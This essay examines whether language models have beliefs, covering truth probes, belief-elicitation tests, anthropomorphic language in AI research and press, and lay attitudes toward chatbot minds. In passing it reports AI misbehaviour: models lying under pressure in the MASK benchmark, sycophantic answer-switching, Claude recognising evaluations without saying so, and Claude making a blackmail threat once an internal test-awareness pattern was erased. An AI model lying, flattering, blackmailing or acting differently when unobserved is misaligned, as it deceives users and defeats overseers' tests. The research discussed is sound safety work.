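Another worry is that a probe may succeed by picking up on wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports a check on some well-known probes by Marks and Tegmark, using classifiers given only the words of each sentence. These classifiers did little better than guessing on most of the datasets, so wording alone cannot explain why the probes succeed. But a change of wording can still make a probe fail. A words-only classifier trained on "larger than" sentences got every "smaller than" sentence wrong. The probe for Llama-2-13B got only 7% of them right, and the probe for the bigger Llama-2-70B got 55% right.

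Probes also struggle when the truth of a sentence takes several steps to work out. Poulis and colleagues tested probes on sentences like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on these lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. So the activations carried information about the answer, but the probe trained on shorter lists could not detect it. The models tested had at most about nine billion parameters (the settings that training adjusts), so the results may not hold for larger ones.

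### One state or many?

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested uniformity more widely in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* by training probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and descriptions of behaviour that most people consider right. In Llama-3.3-70B, each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind and transferred well to the other four.

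This is good evidence that the model represents something general, but it may be too general to count as belief about the world. One of the "true" statements is "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor." A reader of Tolkien who agrees with that sentence doesn't believe that Frodo existed. If a probe scores Frodo's journey and the boiling point of water equally high, we can't tell from the score alone which of them the model treats as real.

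Ying and colleagues then tested whether a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, uses its representation of truth when it answers questions. They had found some directions in the activations that separated true from false in every domain, and others that did so in only one. For 1,024 factual questions, they compared the probability the model gave the right answer with the probability it gave a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Then they pushed the activations along one direction at a time. The ratio of the right answer's probability to the wrong answer's rose by about 5% on average with the domain-specific directions and fell by about 7% with the general direction.

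These effects were small and mostly strengthened answers the model already favoured. They also make it harder to identify a single belief state, because the general direction does best on uniformity but did not help the model answer correctly, while the directions that did help each worked in only one domain. One explanation Ying and colleagues offer is that the general direction is a blend of the specific ones, and that a probe can read this blend but the model does not use it.

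There is some better evidence of use: according to Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Marks and Tegmark were able to change whether a model treated a statement as true by altering its activations. But Friedman and Duede doubt that even a state that met all four criteria would have to be a belief. It might be what philosophers call acceptance. For example, a barrister may accept during a trial that her client is innocent, and let this guide everything she says in court, without believing it. What she accepts depends on what is at stake, while what she believes should depend on the evidence and stay the same outside court. To tell acceptance from belief, a researcher has to vary the stakes and the evidence and observe what the model does, and current probes are not designed for that.

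### Looking for beliefs in answers

In 2024 Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that behaviour alone could reveal what a language model believes. Economists can find out what a person believes by offering her bets, because she wants the money. A language model can't collect winnings, and it is unclear whether it would care about them.

Smolin and Wilder offered models bets, although no money was involved. Their 16 questions about each case asked for one numerical probability, two ratings on five-point scales and 13 yes-or-no decisions. They used the decisions to predict the probability judgements, and vice versa. They found that a single number for a degree of belief predicted capable models' answers well.

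Predicting a system's behaviour successfully does not by itself show that the system has beliefs, since a metronome is predictable and has none. In a blog post, Wilder adds that any behaviour would fit some sufficiently bizarre set of beliefs. Researchers therefore have to specify in advance how a reasonably rational believer would act, which Smolin and Wilder do with a formula linking belief to choice.

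Smolin and Wilder also ran a harder test. They fitted the formula to two of their three subject areas and two wordings of the decision, then used it to predict answers in the third area with a third wording. For the most capable models, it still accounted for roughly 60 to 80% of the variation. This is more impressive than the main result because the formula had not been fitted to the new questions.

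They conclude that early language models are not necessarily worth describing as having beliefs, while highly capable ones are. Their data support a somewhat more favorable view of the weaker models. Those models' answers also rose and fell with a common hidden number, but the point at which they switched to "yes" depended on the wording. Many of them needed a higher probability to say "yes" when the question was framed as a bet. This effect had largely disappeared in the strongest models.

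For the best models, a plain request for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of the full set of 16 questions, so a researcher may not need them all. But asking only once can mislead, because a model may reach a different view each time it reasons about a case. Smolin and Wilder had two models write out several separate lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which line of reasoning came before. The statement "the model believes this player is the werewolf" may therefore be true of one run of the model but not another.

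### What counts as a lie

A lie depends on what the speaker believes, so researchers must decide what a model believes before they can count its lies. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nobody is pressing it to deceive. They define a lie as a statement that differs from that belief and that the speaker intends the listener to accept as true.

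One of their test claims concerns the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. The model first receives a prompt that gives it a reason to say something false, perhaps a request for a press statement that would look better with a lower figure. Separately, the researchers ask a neutral question about the same fact three times. For yes-or-no claims, they add two indirect questions. Another language model then extracts the model's position from each reply. The researchers record "no belief" if the neutral answers conflict and "evasive" if the model dodges the issue under pressure, and they count neither as a lie.

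Under this definition, a model that consistently gives the wrong poverty rate is mistaken but honest, but one that holds the wrong figure and states the right one under pressure has lied, even though its statement is true. This separates honesty from knowledge. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to be less honest.

The share of test cases in which a model lied ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Both are old models, and the researchers wrote the prompts to provoke lies, so the figures are weak evidence of how often an assistant lies in everyday use.

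Ren and colleagues measured whether what a model prints under pressure contradicts what it prints otherwise. They wrote scenarios in which a false statement could plausibly deceive someone, and treated the intent as part of the scenario rather than testing for it. Such a contradiction from a human press officer would be strong evidence of lying, because we already know that people have intentions, but a model could also produce it by following instructions to write on someone else's behalf.

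Deciding what a model believed when it answered can also be difficult. Ying and colleagues asked a model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a note from a user who claimed expertise, such as a PhD in mathematics, and preferred a different answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new answer as a "sycophantic lie". Probes trained on the five kinds of truth could hardly detect these lies, scoring about 0.55.

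The probes may have missed the lies, or some of the switches may not have been lies. A student who changes her answer because a mathematician disagrees may have changed her mind. For this reason, Ren and colleagues avoided prompts that offer new evidence. A probe trained on the sycophancy cases detected them almost perfectly, so the activations do differ when a model changes its answer to agree with a user. But this doesn't show whether the model still held its original answer to be true.

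### Turning internal activity into text

A probe tests only for what its builder chose to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a more open-ended method, developed at Anthropic, that uses two copies of the language model under study. One copy learns to describe an activation vector in words, and the other learns to rebuild the vector from that description alone. Both are trained to make the rebuilt vector resemble the original.

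Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that at the start of training, the descriptions offer little insight and the rebuilt vectors differ greatly from the originals. Both improve as training continues, and the descriptions begin to mention things like a user's occupation when the conversation has given clues to it.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the method to look for unwanted behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report cases in which Claude "believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated". Here, "believed" means that a description produced from the activations mentioned a test when Claude's own output did not. The team supported such findings with other methods, including changes to the prompt. This support matters because the training does not directly reward truthful descriptions. A description could be good enough to rebuild the vector and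 still contain a false detail.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies model internals, now gives this kind of work more weight. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explained that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it out, so reading what they write may reveal less. Anthropic already monitors models in use with tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A reading such as "Claude believes this is a test" is therefore a good reason to investigate, but weak evidence on its own.

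### Which thin claims hold up

The best-supported claim from studies of models' internals is that their activations differ between true and false statements of simple fact, including negated ones. The best-supported claim from studies of behaviour is that the most capable models answer questions about uncertain cases much as they would if they had a single degree of belief about each case.

None of these studies connects the two claims. Poulis and colleagues examined activations but not the models' output, while Smolin and Wilder examined answers but not the models' internals. A thin belief has to track truth and guide output, and the evidence for the second is weaker. That evidence comes mainly from experiments that alter activations. The effects were sometimes small, and for the most general direction they were the opposite of what was expected.

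Researchers have heavily tested models on sentences like "Paris is in France", so it is reasonable to say, in a thin sense, that a capable model believes that one. Tests on sentences about cities give little support for saying that a model believes a particular mole is harmless.

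## How research words take on everyday meanings in public

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers were naming parts of their programs after abilities they only hoped the programs had. A programmer would call a piece of code UNDERSTAND or GOAL, and then talk as if the program understood things or had goals. McDermott called these names "wishful mnemonics" (a mnemonic is a name that reminds programmers what a piece of code is for). He suggested calling the code G0034 instead, and seeing whether the programmer could convince himself or anyone else that G0034 did some part of what people mean by understanding.

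The same exercise works on a probe. Suppose a researcher calls the probe's score "G0034" rather than "the model's belief". She can still report that G0034 is high for true sentences about cities and low for false ones. But her readers will probably ask whether G0034 affects what the model prints, and what happens to it when someone adds "not" to a sentence. If she calls the score a "belief", they may assume she has already answered those questions.

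McDermott thought programmers were the people most likely to be misled by the names they chose. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) points out that until the 1990s, human-like language about AI circulated mostly among experts who shared an idea of its limits. Now people who have never read a research paper use the systems and read about them.

### Two meanings in one word

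Polysemy means that one word has several related meanings. "Book" means the object in "a heavy book" and the story in "a sad book", and people understand the difference without effort. LaCroix and colleagues call this innocent polysemy. It becomes strategic when a speaker gains something from using two meanings at once, though this can still be harmless. In Making Science Public's *Polysemy, power and ethics in AI discourse*, Brigitte Nerlich, who has studied ambiguity in conversation, gives the example of someone who admits to having cold feet and is offered a pair of socks.

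LaCroix and colleagues call the harmful kind "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslighting". A speaker gives a familiar word a narrow technical definition, then uses it where people will think of the familiar meaning. This gives that audience a false impression, but if anyone objects, the speaker can claim to have meant the technical definition.

A company might announce, "Our model believes it is being watched," and newspapers might then report that the machine is suspicious. If a critic objects that a program can't be suspicious, the company might reply that "believes" only meant that a probe gave a high score. That reply may be accurate, but far fewer people will read it than read the announcement.

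LaCroix and colleagues cite as an example the paper by Wei and colleagues that popularised "chain-of-thought" prompting, a technique that gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. In the text, Wei and colleagues leave open whether the network is "actually 'reasoning'", but their title, "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models", uses the word without quotation marks. Developers have since built such words into their software. The Chinese model Qwen3, for example, has a setting called "enable thinking", which makes it write longer and more elaborate responses.

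This can happen without anyone planning to deceive. LaCroix and colleagues argue that a researcher who sincerely means only the narrow sense can still contribute to it, because a striking term makes a paper look new, helps a product stand out and gives journalists a story. They compare the process to political dogwhistles, phrases with a coded meaning for some listeners, which people can repeat without knowing the code. They still hold the researcher responsible because she can foresee how the public will take the word. They call continuing to use it "wilful disregard" and argue that adding a footnote or quotation marks doesn't remove that responsibility.

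"Strategic" usually implies intent, but LaCroix and colleagues use the word inconsistently. Early in their paper, they say that strategic polysemy occurs when a speaker intends to convey distinct senses. Later they say that the term covers foreseeable effects, whatever the speaker intended. Nerlich, who admired the paper, wrote that in glosslighting "the speaker knows both meanings and exploits the gap". This is the everyday sense of "strategic", which the paper explicitly sets aside. One reader proves little, but her description illustrates how easily a definition can get lost, even between specialists.

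A bigger weakness is that LaCroix and colleagues present no evidence about lay readers. They explain how the spread of research terms might mislead non-experts, but do not show that it does. They say that a human-like interpretation is "virtually guaranteed" where non-experts meet these terms, and much of their moral case depends on this claim. If readers mostly took "the model believes" as shorthand, researchers would have little harm to foresee.

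They mainly propose that researchers describe mechanisms literally when writing for outsiders and avoid terms that will predictably mislead these readers. They ask the same of journalists. As an aid rather than a rule, they offer a table of translations in which "honesty" becomes "reliability under specific benchmarks" and "knowledge" becomes "statistical association or memorised text".

Some of these translations create problems of their own. LaCroix and colleagues replace "hallucination", the usual word for a model's fabrications, with "output divergence from training distribution", which roughly means text unlike what the model was trained on. Yet elsewhere in the same paper, they say that a made-up citation is a likely sequence given that training. A literal-sounding phrase can also assume too much. In their entry for "introspection", they write that a model does not access its own internal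 states, but researchers are still testing whether it does.

### From a paper to a headline

In April 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a study of emotion in the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. The company announced it the same day in Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). *Wired* covered it, and a science website then reprinted part of that article under a new headline, Genetic Literacy Project's *AI with human feelings?* (2026). The wording changed along the way:

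| Stage | Verb and object | Caution that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, Sofroniew and colleagues | Models "appear to exhibit emotional reactions"; researchers "find internal representations of emotion concepts" | The finding is about concepts of emotions |
| Announcement, Anthropic | Models "act like they have emotions" | "Act like" |
| News article, as reprinted | Models "have digital representations of human emotions" | "Representations", and "functional emotions" in quotation marks |
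| New headline, Genetic Literacy Project | Claude "edges closer" to human feelings | A question mark |

The article makes an important but easily missed change by describing representations of emotion concepts as "representations of human emotions". A model needs a representation of the concept of fear to predict text about frightened people, and a novelist uses one when writing about a fear she doesn't feel. The article's phrase can mean the same thing, but it can also suggest that the model has the emotions themselves. The new headline leaves out representations and implies that Claude is getting closer to having human feelings, although the study's claim was about representations and their effect on behaviour.

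Other journalists kept more of the caution. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?* has quotation marks around the key word in its headline and says that Claude "appears to express" emotions and displays "something like emotion".

The everyday word "believe" was in the research paper before any journalist saw it. In their summary, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that Claude "believed" it was being evaluated, without defining the word or putting it in quotation marks. The main caveat comes further on, where they explain that the model's true belief is "unobservable". They could only check whether their readings rose and fell as expected, for example whether they were higher in tests than in ordinary use.

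Anthropic announced this work as a way of "turning Claude's thoughts into text". According to the announcement, the method's descriptions indicate that Claude "is aware it is being evaluated" on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test. Anthropic warns in the announcement that the descriptions can be wrong, but does not explain how the researchers counted these problems.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random points in each of Claude's transcripts, generated a description at each point, and counted the whole transcript as aware if even one description referred to a test. One description that counted was "Consistent with swebench task format". A student may recognise the style of an exam question without believing that she is sitting an exam. The measure does pick up something, since it flagged less than 1% of ordinary conversations, but saying that at least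 one description in 50 mentioned a test is a much weaker claim than saying that Claude is aware.

Even a critic of the announcement used the stronger wording. In *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, Dubach complained that three structural problems the researchers acknowledge in the paper were left out of the press release, but he also wrote, without scare quotes, that Claude "is thinking it is being tested".

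News headlines can be more careful than the company announcements they cover. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude has a small set of internal patterns, each linked to a word, which can become active without the model printing that word. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) says that an active pattern means Claude has the word "on its mind", and uses the phrase "internal thoughts" without comment. Martindale (2026) covered the study for the technology site Tom's Hardware under the headline *Anthropic says it can read Claude's 'thoughts'*, which attributes the claim to Anthropic and puts "thoughts" in quotation marks.

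A headline can also be tentative about one claim while presupposing another. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) leaves open whether models know their own thoughts but presupposes that they have thoughts. The line beneath the headline puts "thoughts" in quotation marks.

### How common the wording is

A few examples can't show what is typical. The automated test that Ibrahim and Cheng ran on research abstracts uses a method called AnthroScore, which hides a word and guesses what belongs there. In "The model believes the answer is Paris", it hides "the model" and uses a small language model called RoBERTa to estimate how well "he", "she" and "it" would fit the gap. The score is

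score = log( (P(he) + P(she)) / P(it) )

where P is the probability that RoBERTa gives each word. Suppose "he" and "she" together get 0.3 and "it" gets 0.1. The score is log 3, or about 1.1, and anything above zero counts as human-like. In "The model has nine billion parameters", "it" would presumably fit far better, so the score would be negative.

Ibrahim and Cheng looked for human-like language in 158,847 computer science abstracts from 2023 and 2024 that mentioned a system, network or model. The share with at least one sentence containing such language rose from 34% to 40%. In an older collection of 41,836 abstracts on computational linguistics, the share rose from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2022. Papers on interpretability, ethics and dialogue were among the most likely to contain this language. Claims about what a model "believes" internally come from interpretability research, so journalists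 who cover that research will probably encounter this language often.

The trend is more reliable than the exact levels. Ibrahim and Cheng's chart for 2023 and 2024 stops at 30%, which doesn't fit the percentages in their text, though both show an increase. Their method picks up any sentence where a person would fit in place of the model, such as "the model struggles with long questions", so it doesn't measure how often researchers write "believes". An abstract counts if it has at least one such sentence, so the figure of 48% for papers on language models is a share of abstracts, not of sentences.

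The best comparison for news comes from the 2024 paper in which Myra Cheng and other colleagues introduced AnthroScore. They found that news headlines used more human-like wording than the research papers the headlines cited. So Tom's Hardware's caution may be the exception, although a higher AnthroScore does not mean that a headline is less accurate.

Companies also use these words to sell products. Zhang, Blodgett and Markl (2026), in *A natural language interface for everyday life*, studied the websites of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, focusing on models from 2024 and 2025. OpenAI advertised GPT-5 as having "built-in thinking", and Google called Gemini "your partner in complex reasoning". A Google video listed "understand" and "think" alongside "see" and "hear", as if they were all types of input. Zhang and colleagues chose this material because it was highly promotional, and they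 interpreted it rather than counting words, so their study can't show how common the language is elsewhere.

Zhang and colleagues cite Philip Agre, who observed decades ago that AI terms like "planning" are elastic, because they refer to a particular algorithm and also to anything that people could plausibly call planning. This elasticity helps explain why the words are useful. On their websites, the companies use "planning" for a date night, a month of meals and a research project without saying what would count as doing it well, so a customer can imagine whatever kind of planning she needs.

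The product page did not define "built-in thinking", which complicates the idea that a word starts out with a careful definition and loses it on the way to the public. Zhang and colleagues also observe that company research blogs, which used to address specialists, now reach a wide audience and often mix scientific results with sales material. A reader may therefore see "thinking" presented as a finding and as a product feature on the same site, with little to distinguish the two.

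### The case for borrowed words

Sciences borrow ordinary words and give them technical meanings. Physicists say that someone who holds a heavy suitcase still for an hour does no work on it, and people don't consider this deceptive. LaCroix and colleagues accept that such borrowing is normal and can be productive. Their example is "reward", which computer scientists took from the psychology of learning and used in their algorithms. Neuroscientists then used those algorithms to explain what dopamine does in the brain. That exchange would have been harder if each field had invented its own term.

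Ibrahim and Cheng make a similar concession about language models. They think comparisons with people helped inspire chain-of-thought prompting and the training that teaches models to follow instructions, and that human-like terms may make it easier to involve non-specialists in decisions about AI. But they object that researchers rely on such comparisons too much and overlook other ideas. They want researchers to use both, a milder position than McDermott's.

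Many researchers also define their terms openly. Ji-An and colleagues, for example, state in a footnote that they use words like "thought" and "deception" without implying consciousness or human-like mechanisms. LaCroix and colleagues quote this footnote as an example of researchers using human-like words while disclaiming their usual meaning. That criticism seems harsh, since giving no definition is surely worse. Their argument that the footnote doesn't solve the problem is stronger, because a journalist can repeat the word in a headline, where there is no room for the footnote.

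Some researchers would not want to limit a word to a narrow definition, because they think its everyday meaning partly applies. In its July announcement, Anthropic distinguishes brain activity that people can describe and control, such as a plan to go shopping, from activity that they can't, such as adjusting their posture, and argues that "a similar distinction has emerged" in Claude. As evidence, it reports that Claude can say which words are active in the special set of patterns, and can change them when someone asks it to think about something else.

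If that is right, "thinking about" a word does more than label a pattern of numbers. It also implies that the model can report the pattern and change it on request, as a person often can with a thought. Other researchers can test both abilities. The charge of glosslighting fits poorly here because Anthropic is defending part of the ordinary meaning. Its critics have to show that the similarity is weaker than the company suggests, or that readers will assume similarities that no one has tested, such as conscious experience.

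*Anthropic研究发现Claude内部自发组织出类人类意识机制的结构* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, acknowledges that Anthropic's researchers clearly separate making information available from subjective experience. But it argues that their title, choice of theory and comparisons with people still create the impression that Claude has an inner world, and that this impression also suits a company with a product to distinguish. The commentary itself has two titles. The one attached to the link is a claim that Claude has organised a structure resembling the human mechanism of consciousness, while the one on the page is a question about whether the research really shows that Claude has an inner world.

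Huxiu also argues that excitement about Claude having an inner life overshadowed a safety finding, a problem that doesn't depend on anyone believing Claude is conscious. In a test that gave Claude the chance to blackmail someone, researchers found an internal pattern marking the situation as a test before Claude had replied. When they erased the pattern, Claude made the threat. That result casts doubt on how well such tests predict a model's behaviour.

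## Whether lay people tell human beliefs from thin ones

Lay readers may take "the model believes" to mean something less than human belief. A driver who says that the satnav thinks she is still on the motorway doesn't expect it to have feelings about the mistake. The complaint about human-like description rests on the assumption that lay readers have only one idea of belief, the human one, and apply it wherever they meet the word.

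Most of the evidence on whether they do is indirect. Researchers have usually asked about a neighbouring distinction, the one between thinking and feeling.

### Thinking without feeling

Reuter, in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, reviews two decades of research on how ordinary people understand minds. In an influential 2007 study, Gray, Gray and Wegner had more than 1,200 people compare pairs of characters, such as a frog and a fetus, and say which was more capable of something, such as feeling hunger. The characters also included God, a dead person and a robot. The capacities fell into two groups. Characters that seemed able to feel hunger also seemed able to feel fear, pain and pleasure, and Gray and colleagues called this group "experience". They called the other group, which included planning and memory, "agency". Later researchers had each participant rate a single character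 on many capacities and found three groups: bodily feelings, social emotions, and perceiving and thinking.

In a 2010 experiment, participants read about a character called David, who was either an ordinary human, a human with a computer in place of a brain, a robot with a human brain or a robot with a computer. They then rated how strongly they agreed that David feels pain and that he believes that 2 + 2 = 4. Ratings for belief did not differ reliably between the four versions of David, but ratings for pain did, and the ordinary human's differed from those of all three others. A second experiment, which replaced pain with an emotion, gave similar results.

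The evidence that lay people draw the distinction they are supposed to lack is weaker than it looks. Each experiment had little more than a hundred participants at most, and in both, a direct test of whether the pattern for belief differed from the pattern for feeling was inconclusive.

Larger and more recent results for chatbots are similar. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 US adults with no special training how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states, on a scale from 1 to 100. The survey took place in the summer of 2024. The ten states related to intelligence, including knowing, reasoning and planning, averaged 59, while the ten related to experience, such as fear, guilt and happiness, averaged 12. In an experiment with short videos, reported by Chen, Kim and colleagues in *Portraying Large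 Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, participants with at most a basic knowledge of AI also rated thinking well above feeling.

So most adults do not treat a machine's mind as all or nothing. But full belief differs from thin belief in more than consciousness. A respondent who rates ChatGPT 60 for knowing and 1 for fear separates intelligence from emotion, but may still assume that it means what it says, that it will say the same tomorrow, or that it would have mentioned any doubts. None of the 20 items measured these assumptions.

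### How many people think ChatGPT is conscious

Someone who thinks ChatGPT has conscious experiences could easily take "the model believes" in the full human sense, so it matters how common this view is. In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, Colombatto and Fleming (2024) made an early attempt to measure it. They explained to 300 US residents what they meant by consciousness, then asked them to rate ChatGPT from 1 (clearly has no conscious experiences) to 100 (clearly has them). Two thirds of the participants chose a number above 1.

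The two thirds included anyone who answered 2 out of 100, which effectively means "almost certainly not", but the publicity made the result sound more dramatic. The University of Waterloo, where Colombatto works, quoted her as saying that for most of the general public "AI consciousness is already a reality". Live Science ran its article under the headline *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* and added "just like humans" in the first sentence.

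In the 2025 study, which used the same scale, the median answer was 6, and a minority with much higher ratings pulled the average up to 22. Because 57% of participants chose a number above 1, a headline writer could again report that most people see some chance of consciousness, even though about half of the participants answered 6 or less.

In the later survey, 43% of participants ruled out consciousness altogether, compared with 33% in the survey 13 months earlier. The later participants also did a quiz with advice from ChatGPT, so the two surveys are not strictly comparable. Still, these figures don't support the common view, which Shevlin shares in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, that the public is increasingly inclined to see minds in these systems.

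Shevlin cites a much broader survey by Global Dialogues, with more than 3,000 participants in seventy countries. About a third reported that they had at some point believed their chatbot to be conscious. Arabic speakers were much more sceptical than average, and southern Europeans were more open to the idea. This figure is hard to compare with the median of 6 out of 100 because that median came from a question about people's considered opinion, while Global Dialogues asked whether the idea had ever seemed true, even briefly. The same person could honestly answer yes to Global Dialogues and give a rating of 1 out of 100.

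In the 2025 data from Colombatto's group, people who thought ChatGPT more capable of feelings also tended to think it more conscious. Ratings of its intelligence were less strongly related to ratings of its consciousness. *AI models as consciousness attributors* summarises another survey, in which a chatbot's apparent knowledge did less to make its side of a dialogue seem conscious than its emotional expression and reflection on its own thinking. Most people, then, seem able to say that a model knows a great deal without committing themselves to the view that it feels anything.

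### What 5 out of 7 means

A respondent who gives a language model 5 out of 7 for "knowing things" may mean that it contains a lot of information as an encyclopedia does, that it has something like thin beliefs, or that it knows things in the way her doctor does. She may also be unsure what the question means and pick a number slightly above the middle. The rating doesn't distinguish between these cases, and it doesn't separate how much she thinks the model knows from how confident she is that it knows anything.

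Averages can also hide disagreement. In the 2010 experiment, 11 people agreed that the human with a computer for a brain felt pain, 8 disagreed and 6 did neither. An average of those answers would fall near the middle of the scale and make everyone seem undecided, although most had taken a side.

Philosophers have argued about the same problem with the word "see". Reuter describes an experiment by Sytsma and Machery in which participants read about a simple robot called Jimmy that could tell colours apart. On a scale from 1 (clearly no) to 7 (clearly yes), lay people averaged 5.15 when asked whether Jimmy saw red and 2.54 when asked about a robot feeling pain. People with a background in philosophy averaged only 3.48 on whether Jimmy saw red.

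Sytsma and Machery concluded that lay people don't share the philosophers' idea of conscious experience, since philosophers treat seeing red and feeling pain as standard examples of it. Critics replied that "see red" can mean either having a visual experience of red or just picking out red objects, which a robot can do without any visual experience. Lay people may have meant only the second. Sytsma and Ozdemir then asked whether the robot Jimmy "experienced" red, and the average answer hardly changed. Reuter thinks this suggests that people did mean an experience. But he also reports that "experience" in everyday conversation doesn't mean what philosophers mean by it, so the new question may have been as ambiguous as the old one.

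Sentence structure can also create an apparent distinction. Knobe and Prinz found that people rated "Acme Corporation regrets its recent decision" 6.1 out of 7 for how natural it sounded, but gave "Acme Corporation feels regret" only 2.8. They took this as a sign that people attribute thoughts to companies but not feelings. Arico noticed that only the first sentence specified what the regret was about. When he varied this detail and the word "feeling" separately, "feeling" made no difference, while adding a phrase like "about the court's ruling" made a large one. Answers to survey questions about whether a model "knows" or "feels" something could also depend on how the sentences are built.

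One solution is to ask people whether they mean a word literally. In unpublished work, Arico and colleagues had people rate sentences from 1 (figuratively true) to 7 (literally true). "Einstein was an egghead" was a clear case of a figuratively true sentence, and "Carpenters build houses" of a literally true one. People tended to treat sentences like "Some corporations want tax cuts" as literally true.

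Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, asked a similar question about artificial agents. They were studying blame, which normally requires that the person knew what might happen. Their participants read about a human, a company or an AI-driven robot that risked causing harm, and judged what the agent had known. Participants were generally unwilling to say that the robot "knew" only in a metaphorical sense. Stuart and Kneer had offered that option because they expected people to say that the robot didn't "really" know.

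This experiment is the most direct evidence that people don't use such words only as figures of speech. It doesn't show that they mean the words in the full human sense. A driver might insist that her satnav really knows where the car is, and mean only that it has the right position and uses it to give directions. She would be using "know" literally, but in a thin sense. Stuart and Kneer accept that on some accounts of knowledge, an artificial agent can have it "without any controversy". A choice between literal and metaphorical therefore leaves out the option that matters most here, that the system really has the information but has no feelings or commitments about it. The experiment also came before ChatGPT, and an imaginary robot in a story about blame differs considerably from a chatbot on someone's phone.

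A better method would be to ask what people expect to follow from a belief. Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo (2025) did this for human believers in *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind*, which reports three studies with 1,843 US adults. They distinguish beliefs whose main purpose is to represent the world from beliefs with other purposes, such as showing loyalty to a group. In their example, Jane believes that a Republican will win the next election because she has studied American politics, and Jack believes it because he belongs to a club of young conservatives. Observers might expect Jane to change her mind more readily than Jack if the polls shift.

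Vesga and colleagues found that lay people distinguish between the two kinds of belief. Participants predicted different values and behaviour for the two kinds of believer, even when the content of the belief and the believer's certainty were the same. Jane and Jack are both people, with everything that full belief involves, so the difference between them is not the difference between thin and full belief. But the finding shows that lay people have more than one idea of belief and can connect each with different expectations.

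Vesga and colleagues used the choice of verb as one sign to tell the two kinds of belief apart. "Thinks" goes more naturally with beliefs like Jane's, and "believes" with beliefs like Jack's. Another sign is that a belief like Jane's can easily come with a probability, while one like Jack's tends to be all or nothing. This is a problem for researchers who write that a model "believes" something, because they usually mean a thin belief, which is more like Jane's, but use a verb that suggests loyalty and conviction. Ratings of language models hint at the same problem. Chen and colleagues' participants rated "knowing things" among the models' stronger capacities, but put "holding beliefs" below "being self-aware".

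"The model thinks the answer is Paris" might fit better than "believes", but "thinks" can also suggest that the model has been deliberating. None of these studies compared the two verbs for a machine. Readers may also discount "believes" because it sounds so wrong for a machine, and the poor choice of verb would then do less harm.

### Who might miss the distinction

Averages could hide a smaller group who do confuse the two kinds of belief. People who know little about AI are the most likely to be in it. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) argue that human-like descriptions probably affect vulnerable groups most, citing a 2025 article by Tully and colleagues. Tully and colleagues found that people with lower AI literacy, or less knowledge of how AI works, were more open to using it, more likely to see it as magical, and more likely to feel awe when it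 did things that seem to require human qualities.

People can find AI magical without thinking that it has human beliefs. Someone who thought a chatbot had a mind like her own would find a sympathetic letter from it no more magical than one from a friend. Part of the awe may come from seeing a machine do such things without a mind like ours. Tully and colleagues' result is good evidence that knowledge affects how people respond to AI, and a reason to look for confusion among people who know less about it. But it doesn't show that they are confused about belief in particular.

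In the 2024 survey, the more often people used ChatGPT, the more consciousness they attributed to it. Using a chatbot might gradually make it seem more like a person, but it is equally possible that people who already suspect it has a mind enjoy the conversations more and come back. Across the two US samples, the share of people who saw no consciousness in ChatGPT at all rose as it became more familiar. If use alone explained the link between use and attributed consciousness, one might expect that share to have fallen.

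The results for literacy and for use need not conflict, because people can use AI heavily without learning how it works. Someone can use a chatbot for hours a day without learning that it produces one token at a time. Knowing how a system works also doesn't always stop people from attributing a mind to it. In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, announced that the company's language model LaMDA was conscious, though he knew far more about such systems than most people do.

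Claims about children go further than the evidence. The teachers' blog Educators Technology warns that young children anthropomorphize AI even faster than adults, but gives no data. It also assumes that a student who says an AI "thinks" or "knows" is attributing a human-like mind to it, when whether students mean this is the question at issue.

Chen and colleagues summarise older research showing that younger children often struggle to tell beliefs, intentions and desires apart, and often fail tests that require them to understand that another person has a false belief. Children are also more likely to attribute a mental life to a toy when they are attached to it. A child who is still learning what it means for a person to believe something is unlikely to distinguish that from a thinner kind of belief.

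Vesga and colleagues describe a study in which children aged five to ten, like adults, judged that two people who disagree about the size of germs can't both be right, but that two people who disagree about the prettiest colour can. This suggests that children have at least some sense early on that mental states differ in how they depend on the facts. None of this research was about chatbots, which can hold a conversation as no toy could when most of the research was done.

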